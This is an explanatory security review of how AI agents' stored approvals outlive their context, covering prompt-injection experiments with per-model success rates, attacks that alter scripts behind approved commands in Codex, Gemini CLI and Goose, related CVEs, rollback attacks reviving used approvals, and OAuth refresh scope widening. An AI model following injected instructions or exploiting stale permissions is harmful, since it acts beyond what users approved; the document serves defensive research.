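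An attempt means that the model requests the harmful action. Silent execution means that the layer lets it through without a new approval. Success means that the action has the effect the attacker wanted. After 64 earlier tasks, with permissions stored by tool name, the results were:

| Model | Attempts | Silent execution, if attempted | Success, if executed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
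| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.6% | 99.5% | 74.1% | 35.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40.8% | 99.5% | 68.7% | 27.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 36.2% | 98.2% | 66.7% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.4% | 100% | 74.0% | 11.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6% | 100% | 15.4% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Overall success was zero for every model when there were no earlier tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is 30.6 to 39.5 percentage points.

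Almost all the increase came from silent execution. For GPT-4.1, silent execution rose from zero to 17.3% after one earlier task, 47.5% after four, 85.7% after sixteen and 99.5% after 64. The model attempted the harmful action about as often with no history (36.8% of cases) as with the longest history (40.8%), which makes sense because it cannot see the list of saved permissions. Gemini's attempts fell from 90.3% to 47.6%. The researchers don't attribute this fall to history, and they note that a message about a blocked action can change what a model does next.

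Llama and Claude stayed near zero because they rarely tried to follow the hidden instructions. By the end, the permission layer gave them almost no protection. Claude made one harmful attempt in 508 cases at each history length, and the layer allowed that attempt when there were sixteen or more earlier tasks. Every case introduced the hidden instruction with the same wording, so the experiment doesn't show how these two models would respond to other wordings.

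The starting figure was zero because the layer blocked every harmful action that lacked permission, as if the user had refused each time. Real users sometimes approve actions they shouldn't, which would raise that figure and make the increase smaller.

### Whether narrower rules help

The researchers repeated the experiment with the same 64 earlier tasks but stored the permissions more narrowly. For example, if a user had approved an email to a colleague, a tool-level rule would allow email to anyone, a scope-level rule to any address at the colleague's company, and an exact-resource rule only to that colleague.

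| How the layer stored or limited permissions | Attack success in the four models most affected |
|---|---|
| Tool-level | 11.4–35.1% |
| Scope-level | 1.6–11.6% |
| Exact-resource | 1.2–3.9% |
| Progent | 0–0.9% |
| PAuth | 0% |
| No reuse from earlier tasks | 0% |

Narrower rules removed most of the increase. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attack success fell from 35.1% with tool-level rules to 2.6% with exact-resource rules. The remaining attacks used a resource that an earlier task had used. For example, a user might approve a payment to a supplier in one task, and a hidden instruction in a later task might request another payment to the same supplier. The rule would allow the second payment because it specifies the supplier but doesn't record why the user agreed to pay.

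The published systems Progent and PAuth take the current task into account. In Progent, a language model writes a policy from the user's request, but the researchers tested only the policy written at the start of each task. PAuth ties permissions to the task, which is the only part of its design the researchers implemented.

PAuth's perfect score follows from the design of the test cases, as the researchers acknowledge. Every hidden instruction required an action that the current task didn't need, so a rule that allowed only the current task's actions was certain to block it. A harder test would include attacks that misuse an action the task needs, such as emailing the right colleague the wrong attachment. A drawback of PAuth's rule is that a user who starts a new task has to approve the same actions again, even if nothing about them has changed.

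### Live tests on three coding agents

The second attack experiment used the real approval systems of Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. The attacks changed something the approved action depended on, but not the action itself.

A command consists largely of names. When the release agent runs `python3 run_tests.py`, the operating system finds the program called `python3` and the file called `run_tests.py`, and the script may then load libraries and read configuration files. If any of these has changed since the developer approved the command on Monday, the same command can have a different effect on Wednesday, and an exact match on its text can't detect the change. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, where the check is Monday's approval and the use is Wednesday's run.

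The researchers started with 90 Terminal-Bench tasks and found 133 possible combinations of a task and a type of change. They kept 55 after checking that the change had a visible effect and that the original operation still ran successfully. They chose these cases without running the agents, so they couldn't favour cases where the attack worked.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Cases |
|---|---|---|
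| The program that ran | The command's arguments | 21 |
| The contents of a script | The script's location and the command that ran it | 2 |
| A library that the script loaded | The library's name and the script | 20 |
| A configuration file | The command and the project it acted on | 10 |
| The project or working folder | The command and the relative path in it | 2 |

The researchers ran each case five times without an earlier approval and five times with one. In their detailed example, Goose had to run a benchmark script. During a normal run, an automated controller permanently approved the shell tool, and Goose stored the word "shell". The researchers then altered the script so that it also created a harmless marker file. In all five runs without the stored approval, Goose asked for permission, the controller refused, and no marker appeared. In all five runs with it, Goose ran the script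 without asking, and the script created the marker.

An earlier approval raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points across the three agents. The researchers averaged all 55 cases for each agent, then weighted the three agents equally. Success meant an extra harmless effect in a container, so the figure doesn't measure how much damage an attacker could do.

Attack success generally increased more where the stored rules were broader. Earlier approvals made four of the five types of attack more successful in Goose and three in Gemini CLI, while the increases in Codex were limited. Changes to programs and libraries, the two largest groups, raised success by up to 46 points. Changes to a script's contents produced the largest increases, 30 points in Codex, 60 in Gemini CLI and 90 in Goose, but these figures come from only two cases. Configuration changes raised success only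 in Goose, and success did not increase in either of the two cases with a changed project or folder.

Codex and Goose used the same model, so comparing them is a reasonable way to judge the effect of their rules. Gemini CLI used a different model, which may explain part of its result.

The live tests didn't include OpenCode, so there is no direct measurement for a product that matches exact commands. Codex may also have benefited from variation in how its model wrote commands. When an agent runs the same script with different options or through a different program, a narrow rule fails to match, which protects the user by accident. An exact-command rule would offer no protection whenever the agent repeated the approved command word for word.

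The controller in the Goose example always refused when Goose asked again, but a real developer might not. She would see a request to run the same script she approved on Monday, and would have little reason to refuse unless the prompt showed that the script had changed. The researchers therefore recommend that a program both ask again and show what has changed. They do not specify which details a program should record for each kind of tool.

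### Related flaws in released products

Three published flaws in coding agents also extended trust beyond what the user had agreed to. Each has a CVE number, its identifier in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. All three concern configuration files that can come with a project, and two involve the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to outside tools. An MCP configuration can name a program for the agent to start.

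The flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, is the clearest case of a reused approval. Cursor asked the user to approve each MCP entry the first time it appeared, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu found in *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) that it then recognised the entry only by name. Someone who could write to a shared repository could change the command behind the approved name, and Cursor would run the new command without asking for approval again. The CVE Program's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the severity at 7.2 out of 10 and lists every version before 1.3 as affected.

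Cursor released version 1.3 thirteen days after the researchers reported the flaw. Charikov and colleagues tested that version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. This check might still miss the kind of change made in the live tests, because an entry can start a script that somebody can alter without changing the entry.

In Codex, the problem was a missing approval. Mill and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI*, found that files in a repository could make Codex load its configuration from that repository. Codex then started the programs named there without asking, and it didn't check again when the entries changed. GitHub's security advisory, *GHSA-XRXF-JGV3-QMRM* (2026), describes configuration that Codex loaded without any confirmation from the user, so there was no earlier approval to replay. The preprint *When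 Consent Outlives Context* cites this advisory but presents the case as one of permission retained from earlier interactions. The flaw resembles Cursor's because Codex trusted the configuration for its location, whatever it contained.

The sources disagree about which version fixed it. Mill and Vanunu report that OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0 on 20 August 2025, which stopped project files from redirecting the configuration in this way. They say their own tests confirmed the fix. GitHub lists 0.23.0 as the last affected version and doesn't list a fixed one. The disagreement matters mainly for old installations, since Codex had reached version 0.153.4 by September 2026.

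The Gemini CLI advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), covers two problems. When Gemini CLI ran without a user present, for example to review changes that strangers had submitted to a repository, it automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. In "yolo" mode, it also ignored detailed limits on tools, so a user who had allowed only one harmless shell command had in effect allowed every shell command. The CVE Program's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), the record for CVE-2026-12537, describes only the danger from a malicious settings file and gives it the maximum severity of 10.

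Neither problem involved replaying a user's approval from an earlier task, although the preprint describes the flaw as persisted tool authorisation. Ignoring the limits was closer to a downgrade, because the program applied wider permissions than the user's current policy allowed. Google fixed both problems in version 0.39.1. Gemini CLI now enforces the limits in "yolo" mode and loads a folder's settings only after somebody marks the folder as trusted. Automated workflows that relied on the old behaviour can't load those settings until their owners mark the folder as trusted.

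## Can restoring a saved session bring back a used or withdrawn permission?

Restoring a saved session can revive an approval that someone has withdrawn or the agent has already used, if the platform keeps the approval, or the only record that it has ended, in the saved state. This can happen even when every part of the restore works as designed. In the live tests on coding agents, by contrast, the old approvals were still in force because nobody had withdrawn them.

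### What a checkpoint covers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, and a rollback restores that copy. Platforms offer rollback because long tasks crash and developers want to undo bad work. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve such platforms in *Safe to Resume?* and sorted them by what a rollback restores.

| What the checkpoint saves | Examples | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
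| Framework state, such as the conversation, progress and pending steps | LangGraph and CrewAI, toolkits for building agents | Files and running programs |
| The workspace, mainly project files | The agents Hermes and Cline | Running programs and files outside the project |
| A whole virtual machine, including its memory | E2B, a service that runs agents in isolated machines | Framework state stored elsewhere |

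Products differ in which changes a rewind undoes. Anthropic's file checkpoints track changes that Claude makes with its editing tools but miss changes made by shell commands. A rewind in GitHub's Copilot CLI reverts the entire workspace, including edits people made by hand. If the reviewer had recorded Tuesday's ban on migration edits in a workspace file, a Copilot rewind to Monday would erase the ban.

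Restoring a checkpoint doesn't undo the agent's actions in the outside world. A sent email is still in the recipient's inbox, and a payment is still in the payee's account. Google's documentation for its Agent Development Kit warns that a rewind doesn't manage external dependencies. The rewind also removes everything after the chosen point from the model's context, although the log keeps it. The agent can therefore lose its memory of an action whose effects remain.

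### Execution continuity

Wu and colleagues model an agent as a set of components, such as the conversation, the workspace and each sub-agent. A checkpoint covers some of these components, the set $K$. A rollback at time $t_r$ produces the combination

$$\hat{X} = \left((s_i)_{i \in K},\ (\rho_j)_{j \notin K},\ W^{t_r}\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the saved state of a covered component, $\rho_j$ is whatever state an uncovered component has after the rollback, and $W^{t_r}$ is the outside world as it now stands. These parts can come from three different times.

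Execution continuity is the requirement that everything carried across a recovery still fits a valid history in which no rollback took place. That includes decisions, assumptions and outside effects as well as data. A recovery can break it in two ways:

- In an invalid recovered state, the parts could never have existed together in an uninterrupted run. An example is a record that the tests passed beside code from before the fix.
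- In an invalid recovery transition, the restored state was valid once, but it now allows a step that no uninterrupted run would allow. An example is a second payment from a state saved just before the first.

*DART* (2026), a study of recovery in agents with a fixed workflow, similarly notes that a program may be able to restore an earlier state even though the result matches no valid history.

Wu and colleagues identify five causes. The examples here apply them to the release agent.

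| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete coverage | The checkpoint omits state that later steps need | The code returns to Monday's version, but the agent keeps Tuesday's test results |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The saved conversation reports a fix that the saved code lacks |
| External mismatch | The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | The restored plan includes migration edits that the reviewer has since forbidden |
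| Unbound replay | The agent repeats a step with a different result, but an earlier approval still applies | The agent writes a new patch and relies on approval of the old one |
| Unrecorded effect | The rollback erases the record of an action that took effect | The agent pushes again because it has no record of the first push |

Unbound replay also lets someone retry until they get a better result. If a release depends on passing a random selection of tests, someone who keeps rolling back the session can eventually get a selection that misses the defect.

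### Three demonstrations

The researchers turned three of these failures into complete attacks. In Hermes, the agent removed malicious code from a repository and ran a trusted security check, which the clean version passed. A rollback then restored the malicious files, but the agent still had the passing result and released them without another check. The agent kept the result because Hermes's rollback is incomplete, restoring files but undoing only the latest turn of the conversation.

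The Cline attack exploited a mismatch between the restored task history and the current state of an external mail service. The user had authorised a forwarding rule for a test mailbox. The mail service tracked which mailbox was active, and by the time of the rollback it had switched to the user's real mailbox. Cline restored the task history with the forwarding rule still pending, and the service applied the rule to the real mailbox. In LangGraph, an unrecorded effect led to two payments under one approval.

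The attacker needed some influence over the task, through either a malicious skill (a package of instructions the agent loads) or a service the agent consulted. The platform's normal recovery then completed the attack. The mailbox in the experiment was a controlled test service.

Nobody forged or altered a checkpoint, so a digital signature on each one would have passed inspection. A signature proves who wrote the data and that the data hasn't changed, but it can't prove that the checkpoint is the latest or that the outside world still matches it. Forgery is a separate weakness, and fixing it would not stop an attack that uses only genuine checkpoints. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI all load a forged transcript record as a user message when they resume a session.

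### How often rollback breaks continuity

To measure how common the failures are, Wu and colleagues took 241 tasks from Terminal-Bench and 106 from AgentBench, which covers databases, operating systems and a simulated household. They ran all 347 on five systems, for 1,735 runs in total. A group of AI agents recorded each run, predicted failures, and tested the predictions by restoring one randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own recovery function. Dividing the study's counts by 347 gives these rates:

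| System | Incomplete coverage | Inconsistent checkpoint | External mismatch | Unbound replay | Unrecorded effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 86% | 0% | 29% | 66% | 4.9% |
| CrewAI | 95% | 0% | 0% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Hermes | 73% | 69% | 13% | 63% | 3.2% |
| Cline | 82% | 72% | 0% | 79% | 1.2% |
| E2B | 0% | 0% | 16% | 50% | 0.3% |
| All five | 67% | 28% | 11% | 68% | 2.3% |

The scope of the checkpoints explains much of the pattern. E2B saves files and memory together, so they always match. Hermes and Cline can restore files and conversation to different moments. The researchers warn against using the rates to rank the systems, because the systems create checkpoints at different points in a task.

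These rates count hazards, most of which would need further work to become attacks. The study defines security-relevant state broadly, as any state that could make the task fail or alter its outcome if changed. However, the researchers built attacks from a sample of 30 confirmed failures, and all 30 succeeded when the agent used a malicious skill. They also checked the automated results by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were real.

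Unrecorded effects have the lowest overall rate, mainly because the benchmark tasks seldom do anything lasting through an outside service. The researchers therefore built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the record of it. Recovery failed in 90 cases when the agent acted first, typically by repeating the action, and in 93 when it recorded first, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Cline's zero for external mismatches also depends on the tasks, since the mailbox attack exploited an external mismatch in Cline.

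### One approval, two payments

LangGraph saves its state after each completed step. In the payment demonstration, one step both sent the money and fetched a receipt from the attacker's service.

| Event | Saved state | Payments made |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves the invoice | Approved, not yet paid | 0 |
| The payment goes through | Approved, not yet paid | 1 |
| The receipt request fails, so the step doesn't finish | Approved, not yet paid | 1 |
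| LangGraph resumes and repeats the step | Paid, once the step finishes | 2 |

The user meant to approve one payment. The approval would have counted as used only in the state saved after the step, which LangGraph never saved the first time. The restored state accurately copies a moment when paying was correct, so this is an invalid recovery transition.

Banks often catch such repeats by checking a reference number that the caller supplies. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on "semantic rollback attacks", shows why this check can fail with agents. An ordinary program resends the same request, but a language model writes a new one and may generate a new reference number. In tests with simulated services, all ten restores led to a duplicate payment, compared with none in ten runs without a restore.

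They also tested whether an employee could deliberately rewind an agent to recover a manager's single-use approval and apply it to a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but the server rejected every attempt when it kept its own list of used approvals. The experiments are tiny, but a user of HashiCorp Vault, a system for storing passwords and keys, has reported a similar fault in which a single-use token reappeared after somebody restored a snapshot.

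An approval can also be used twice without a rollback. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested what happens when several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, because each could read the approval as unused before another had recorded its use. When the processes tried to resume one after another, LangGraph refused the extra attempts. Documentation isn't a reliable guide to how a framework handles resumed work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restore doesn't repeat completed work, but Khan found that version 1.15.2 repeated completed steps that had outside effects.

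### Grant 2 after a rollback

Suppose the developer dislikes the agent's recent changes and, on Wednesday morning, rolls the session back to Monday at 16:00. The checkpoint contains grant 2 but not grant 3, so a harness that checks only the session would let the agent edit migrations again.

The recovered state is invalid because it doesn't match the state outside the session. It combines grant 2, which was current on Monday, with the reviewer's decision, which has stood since Tuesday. In an uninterrupted run, grant 2 would not have remained in force after that decision.

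Suppose the developer had limited her passkey confirmation to a single push, which the agent made on Monday at 17:00. The rollback to 16:00 would make that confirmation look unused. The agent could then push again, perhaps with different code, because it would be rewriting the changes.

These two problems need different records. A list of used approvals would stop the second push but not the migration edits, because the agent never used up grant 2; grant 3 replaced it. To stop those edits, the harness also needs to record which grant is the latest. The developer may reasonably want Monday's code back, and the harness can restore it without restoring Monday's permissions.

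### Recording used approvals outside the checkpoint

*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that single-use tokens don't solve the payment problem if the server will issue another token for the same approval. In 10,152 trials of risky actions with unclear outcomes, agents requested an equivalent action again 39.8% of the time. The rate was 58% when the confirmation of success got lost and 24% after a restart or a handover to another agent. A server that records only used tokens would treat each of these requests as new.

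Their system, CapLease, tracks the approval itself:

$$\alpha = (\sigma, e_u, b)$$

Here $\sigma$ identifies the action, including its full arguments and target, $e_u$ is the particular occasion on which the user confirmed it, and $b$ is the number of uses allowed. A database outside the agent holds one record for each pair of action and confirmation, so a repeated request finds the existing record. Before acting, the program must reserve one use in a single indivisible step, which also prevents the simultaneous resumes that Khan tested. A withdrawal goes through the same database and blocks any use that the program hasn't yet reserved. The aim is to guarantee

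$$N_{\text{effect}} \le N_{\text{admit}} \le N_{\text{issue}} \le b$$

where the three counts are the actions that take effect, the uses that the system lets through, and the uses that it makes available.

CapLease prevented every duplicate in the main tests and took 0.92 milliseconds on average. A conventional server-side ledger with the same records did equally well, so the protection comes from the lasting record, not the token's format. Recognising that two differently written requests mean the same thing takes more work, because each tool needs its own rules. Those rules cut the share of equivalent requests that went unrecognised from 13.9% to 0.9%.

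The database must never roll back either, and Xu and colleagues assume that it doesn't. If an administrator restores it from last week's backup, approvals used since that backup become usable again.

### Idempotency keys

The database can limit how often the program tries to pay, but if a reply is lost, the program can't tell whether the bank acted. It can safely resend the request with the same idempotency key, a fixed identifier sent with the original request. A service that has already handled the key returns the earlier result without acting again. CapLease computes the key from its stored record, so the key stays the same however the model rewrites the request.

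This works only if the service supports such keys. When the researchers used a service that ignored the keys, duplicates reappeared. $N_{\text{effect}}$ can then exceed $N_{\text{admit}}$ in the inequality above, even though the other limits still hold.

A repeat can also be intentional, as when a developer returns to an earlier decision to try a different branch of the work. Khan proves that no system can handle both accidental repeats and deliberate branches correctly if requests don't indicate which they are. The interface therefore has to let the caller specify which one she means.

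Zheng and colleagues propose that a language model compare each request after a restore with a log of earlier actions. If the request matches an earlier action in meaning, the agent would receive the old result. Otherwise, the system would block the request until somebody explicitly opened a new branch. Developers wouldn't have to write rules for each tool, but Zheng and colleagues haven't built the system, and they acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or that an attacker could deceive it.

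Another approach is to delay irreversible actions. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) and *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describe systems that hold these actions back until a group of steps is ready to become final. If a failure occurs before then, none of the delayed actions has run, so there is nothing to repeat. Atomix adds only microseconds to each tool call, but its protection depends on classifying irreversible actions correctly. Delaying an action also doesn't suit a task that needs the action's external result before it can continue.

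### Monotonic counters

A monotonic counter only goes up, so it can show that a saved state is old. Research on trusted hardware has used such counters for years. On this hardware, the processor protects a program even from the machine's owner, who can't read or forge the program's saved data but may be able to supply an old copy. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites work on this problem from Memoir (2011) to Nimble (2023).

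*Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a simple scheme in which the program stores a version number $v$ in its encrypted database and the hardware holds a counter $c$. At start-up, the program exits unless $v = c$. If they match, it raises $c$ before accepting any request, which makes every existing copy of the database out of date. It later makes the two numbers equal again so that it can restart.

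If the program crashes before they match, a legitimate restart fails the same check as an attack. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the program can't distinguish the two. Some schemes tolerate crashes by replaying the interrupted operation, but the operation must give the same output every time, which a language model generally doesn't.

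Hardware counters have practical limits too. Those in Intel's SGX system can be increased at most twenty times a second and wear out with use. *SvTPM* (2019) had 256 available. Counters are also usually tied to one machine, and *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) points out that a counter that can't move with the program can't prevent rollback on its own. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) notes that commercial trusted hardware rarely provides counters, and implements them in software.

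Permissions for the release change only a few times in three days, so speed and wear would matter little. Moving between machines matters more, because the harness may resume on a different one. The release's epoch, which counts permission changes, could therefore be kept in a small service outside the harness. (Capability systems can attach an epoch to each reference.) The service should ignore ordinary checkpoints, because otherwise it would also stop the developer from legitimately returning to Monday's code.

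### Checking permission again on resumption

The most direct defence is for the harness to ignore the permissions in the checkpoint and check the current policy system for what the agent may do. If the harness can't reach that system, work stops, which McGuinness prefers to resuming unchecked. This check covers only the moment of resumption, so catching a withdrawal five minutes later requires another check just before the edit.

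Claude Code does part of this. According to the unofficial *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a user who continues her last session from the terminal generally gets back the permission mode it ended in. The main exception is the mode that bypasses permission prompts, which Claude Code never restores, so she has to enable it again at launch. If she picks the session from a list instead, it generally starts in the mode a new session would use. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny an action apply in every mode. A ban on migration edits would therefore hold whichever way she resumed, provided it was written as such a rule and stored where a rollback can't reach it.

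Akka sells software for running agents that fixes the set of people who may approve a run when the run pauses for approval, and later policy changes don't alter that set. Akka presents this as protection against silent changes to work that is already waiting. This keeps the rules predictable for the people involved, but if the policy changed because an approver had left their employer or lost the team's trust, that person would remain on the list for every run that had already paused.

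## Is renewal through OAuth tokens weaker than the first grant?

An OAuth refresh involves fewer checks than the original grant. The authorisation server must keep the refresh within the permissions the user originally approved, but this limit only helps while that approval is still right, which for the release team was until 10:00 on Tuesday.

### What a first grant and a refresh check

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, in its revision of 28 July 2026, sets out how an agent gets its first token for a remote tool:

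1. The harness calls the tool's server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and normally lists the scopes that the call needs.
2. The harness finds the authorisation server that the tool's server relies on and records its identity. It also generates a random secret.
3. The harness opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. The request contains a hash of the secret, the scopes and the address of the tool's server.
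4. The user approves the request, after logging in if necessary.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the harness with a short-lived code that works once.
6. The harness exchanges the code and the secret for an access token and possibly a refresh token.

The secret in steps 2 and 6 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who steals the code can't use it without the secret. In one downgrade attack on PKCE, an attacker removes the hash from the request so that the server skips the later check. RFC 9700, the IETF's security advice for OAuth, requires servers to reject a secret if the earlier request had no hash.

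To refresh a token, the harness sends a single request to the authorisation server, without a browser. *RFC 6749 OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) requires the server to validate the refresh token and, if the client has credentials of its own, to authenticate the client and confirm that the token belongs to it. A program on a company's server can usually keep such credentials secret and is called a confidential client. A coding agent installed on a laptop is usually a public client, because anyone with a copy of the program could extract a secret built into it.

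| Question | First grant | Refresh |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user approve? | Yes | No |
| What limits the scope? | The user's decision and the server's policy | The original grant and the server's policy |
| How does the server recognise the client? | By the PKCE secret, and by the client's credentials if it has any | By the client's credentials if it has any, otherwise mainly by the refresh token |
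| Does anyone check that the task is still wanted? | Only if the user thinks about it | No |

The first grant has limits too. An approval page typically shows the program's name and the scopes, so the developer approves access for the agent rather than for a particular release of it. If she is still logged in to the authorisation server, she may be able to approve with a single click. Hardt advises servers not to approve repeated requests automatically unless they can confirm that they come from the original client.

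### How a narrowed token can become wide again

Suppose the repository's host has separate scopes for ordinary code, migrations and pushes to staging, and the developer approves all three on Monday. On Tuesday, after the reviewer's decision, the harness refreshes its token, requests only ordinary code and pushes, and correctly receives a narrower access token. By Wednesday that token has expired, and the restored harness sends a refresh request without a scope parameter.

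Section 6 of RFC 6749 makes the scope field optional. If $G$ is the scope that the user originally granted and $R$ is the scope in the refresh request, the server must interpret the request as follows:

$$\text{requested scope} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R \subseteq G \\ G & \text{if the request omits the scope} \\ \text{invalid} & \text{if } R \not\subseteq G \end{cases}$$

Wednesday's request therefore counts as a request for all three scopes, and the new access token can cover migrations again. Narrowing the access token on Tuesday didn't narrow the refresh token. Replacing the refresh token doesn't narrow the scope either, because the standard requires the new one to have the same scope as the old one.

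This can happen without an attacker, since the harness only has to leave out the optional scope field. *Refreshing Access Tokens*, a guide for developers, notes that clients typically omit it, but tells servers to respond with the scope they previously issued. Parecki (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token Scope*, also interprets an omitted scope as the scope of the previous access token, and cites the draft of OAuth 2.1, the planned successor to the 2012 standard.

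Implementers have disagreed about this for some time. In a 2024 discussion on the IETF's OAuth mailing list, *Evaluation of Scope Management in Refresh Token Behavior*, one participant pointed out that Curity's server narrows the refresh token itself, so later tokens stay narrow. Another replied that the standard was clear whatever a vendor did. These differences matter to the release agent:

| How the server treats Tuesday's narrower request | Wednesday's refresh without a scope | A refresh that asks for migrations |
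|---|---|---|
| As a limit on one access token (RFC 6749) | Includes migrations | Valid |
| As the new default (Parecki's reading) | Excludes migrations | Valid |
| As a permanent limit on the refresh token (Curity) | Excludes migrations | Invalid |

Only the last of these stops a client that deliberately asks for migrations. Some servers may not let a client narrow its access at all. In *OAuth refreshing the access token scope bug*, a user of F5's authorisation server reported that it rejected any refresh request that didn't repeat the original scopes exactly, including their order.

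According to another message in the 2024 discussion, the server can always issue less than the client requests. If the reviewer's decision changes the authorisation server's own record of the grant, the server can leave migrations out of Wednesday's token, whatever the harness sends. Changing only the harness's next request isn't enough, because a restored harness may send Monday's request again.

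### Refresh-token rotation

With rotation, the authorisation server issues a new refresh token at every refresh and invalidates the previous one, but keeps a record of it. If an invalidated token turns up again, the server detects that two copies are in use.

Suppose a thief copies the release agent's refresh token from a backup on Monday night and uses it before the harness does. The thief gets an access token and a new refresh token. On Tuesday morning the harness presents the original refresh token, which the server has already invalidated. The server can't determine which of the two is the thief, but it can revoke the whole chain of tokens and make the developer log in again. If the harness had refreshed first, the server would have detected the reuse when the thief presented the old token.

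Rotation exposes a stolen refresh token only if both the thief and the harness use their copies. If the release finishes on Monday evening and the harness never refreshes again, the thief can keep exchanging each refresh token for a new one. The thief can also do this during a long pause, until the agent resumes. Rotation doesn't protect against a stolen access token, which works until it expires or somebody revokes it.

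Agents can trigger false alarms. A harness may crash after the server issues a new refresh token but before the harness saves it, or two sub-agents may try to use the same token at once. Restoring an old checkpoint can also bring back a refresh token that the server has since replaced. The alarm is useful in that case because it stops the harness from renewing access with old state. Accepting old tokens for a while would help agents recover smoothly, but a thief could also use a stolen token during that time.

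Hardt's 2012 OAuth 2.0 standard made rotation, which replaces a refresh token each time it is used, optional. For public clients, RFC 9700 requires either rotation or refresh tokens that work only for the client that received them.

### Tokens tied to a key

A sender-constrained token works only for a client that can prove it holds a particular secret. There are two common ways to do this. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *RFC 9449*, define DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which works at the level of individual requests. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes the steps:

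1. The client generates a pair of keys and keeps the private key on its device.
2. When it asks for a token, it signs a short-lived proof with the private key.
3. The authorisation server ties the token to a hash of the public key.
4. The client signs a new proof for every request to a service, which checks that the key matches the token.

In mutual TLS, the client presents its own certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, and the server ties the token to that certificate. Either way, someone who finds the release agent's token in a log file can't use it without the private key.

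The protection depends on where the harness keeps that key. If a saved checkpoint of the session contains both the token and the key, anyone who steals it can use the token. Rosomakho and Weith (2025) propose an extension to DPoP that would let a refresh token use a different key from the access token. A harness could then keep the refresh key in more secure storage and use it only occasionally, while the key for everyday requests stayed readily available to the agent.

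RFC 9700 recommends sender-constrained access tokens but doesn't require them. It also recommends limiting each access token to one service, or a few, and to particular actions and resources. A newer kind of OAuth request can describe those actions in more detail than a list of scopes.

None of this stops a confused deputy. A misled agent's harness has the right token and key, so it signs a valid proof for the harmful request too. Rotation doesn't detect the attack because there is only one copy of the token, and a narrow scope only limits the damage. RFC 9700's attacker model includes attackers who run malicious websites, control the network or obtain an access token, but not those who write text that changes what an honest client requests.

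### Services that still accept plain bearer tokens

Tying a token to a key protects it only if the service checks the key. A service that predates DPoP may ignore the tie, so a thief can use the token as an ordinary bearer token. The authorisation server can also weaken the protection by issuing a plain token whenever a request lacks a DPoP proof. Someone with a stolen, unconstrained refresh token could then get a plain token by leaving the proof out.

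To prevent this kind of downgrade, the authorisation server has to refuse requests that lack a proof, and each service has to reject the token when it is presented as a bearer token. This may lock out older clients, a problem the fix for TLS renegotiation also had.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) doesn't rule out this weakness. Its core authorisation rules require clients to send access tokens in a bearer header and don't mention DPoP or mutual TLS. WorkOS writes that MCP recommends sender-constrained tokens for public clients, including AI agents, but the core rules don't contain that recommendation. They refer developers to separate security requirements, which cover token theft and other risks.

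### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, an attacker used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI website chatbot owned by the sales-software firm Salesloft. Customers had connected Drift to other services, most importantly Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The attacker used the tokens directly, without tricking the chatbot, so this was a large-scale replay of genuine grants.

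Salesloft hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate and published its findings on Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Together with the report by Google's and Mandiant's own staff, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, they give this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| March to June | The attacker gets into Salesloft's GitHub account and downloads material from several repositories |
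| Later | The attacker enters Drift's cloud environment and takes customers' OAuth tokens |
| 8 to 18 August | The attacker uses the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce systems |
| 9 August | The attacker reads email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce |
| 28 August | Google warns customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised |

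Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The attacker searched the exported data for passwords and keys that could give access to other systems. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in Salesforce's core platform. Salesforce received tokens that its customers had legitimately approved earlier, and no customer had to approve anything again.

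The limits on the tokens did hold. Within an organisation's Google Workspace, the attacker could reach only the accounts whose owners had connected them to Drift. OAuth also made the response easier, because Salesloft could invalidate the tokens centrally. Customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

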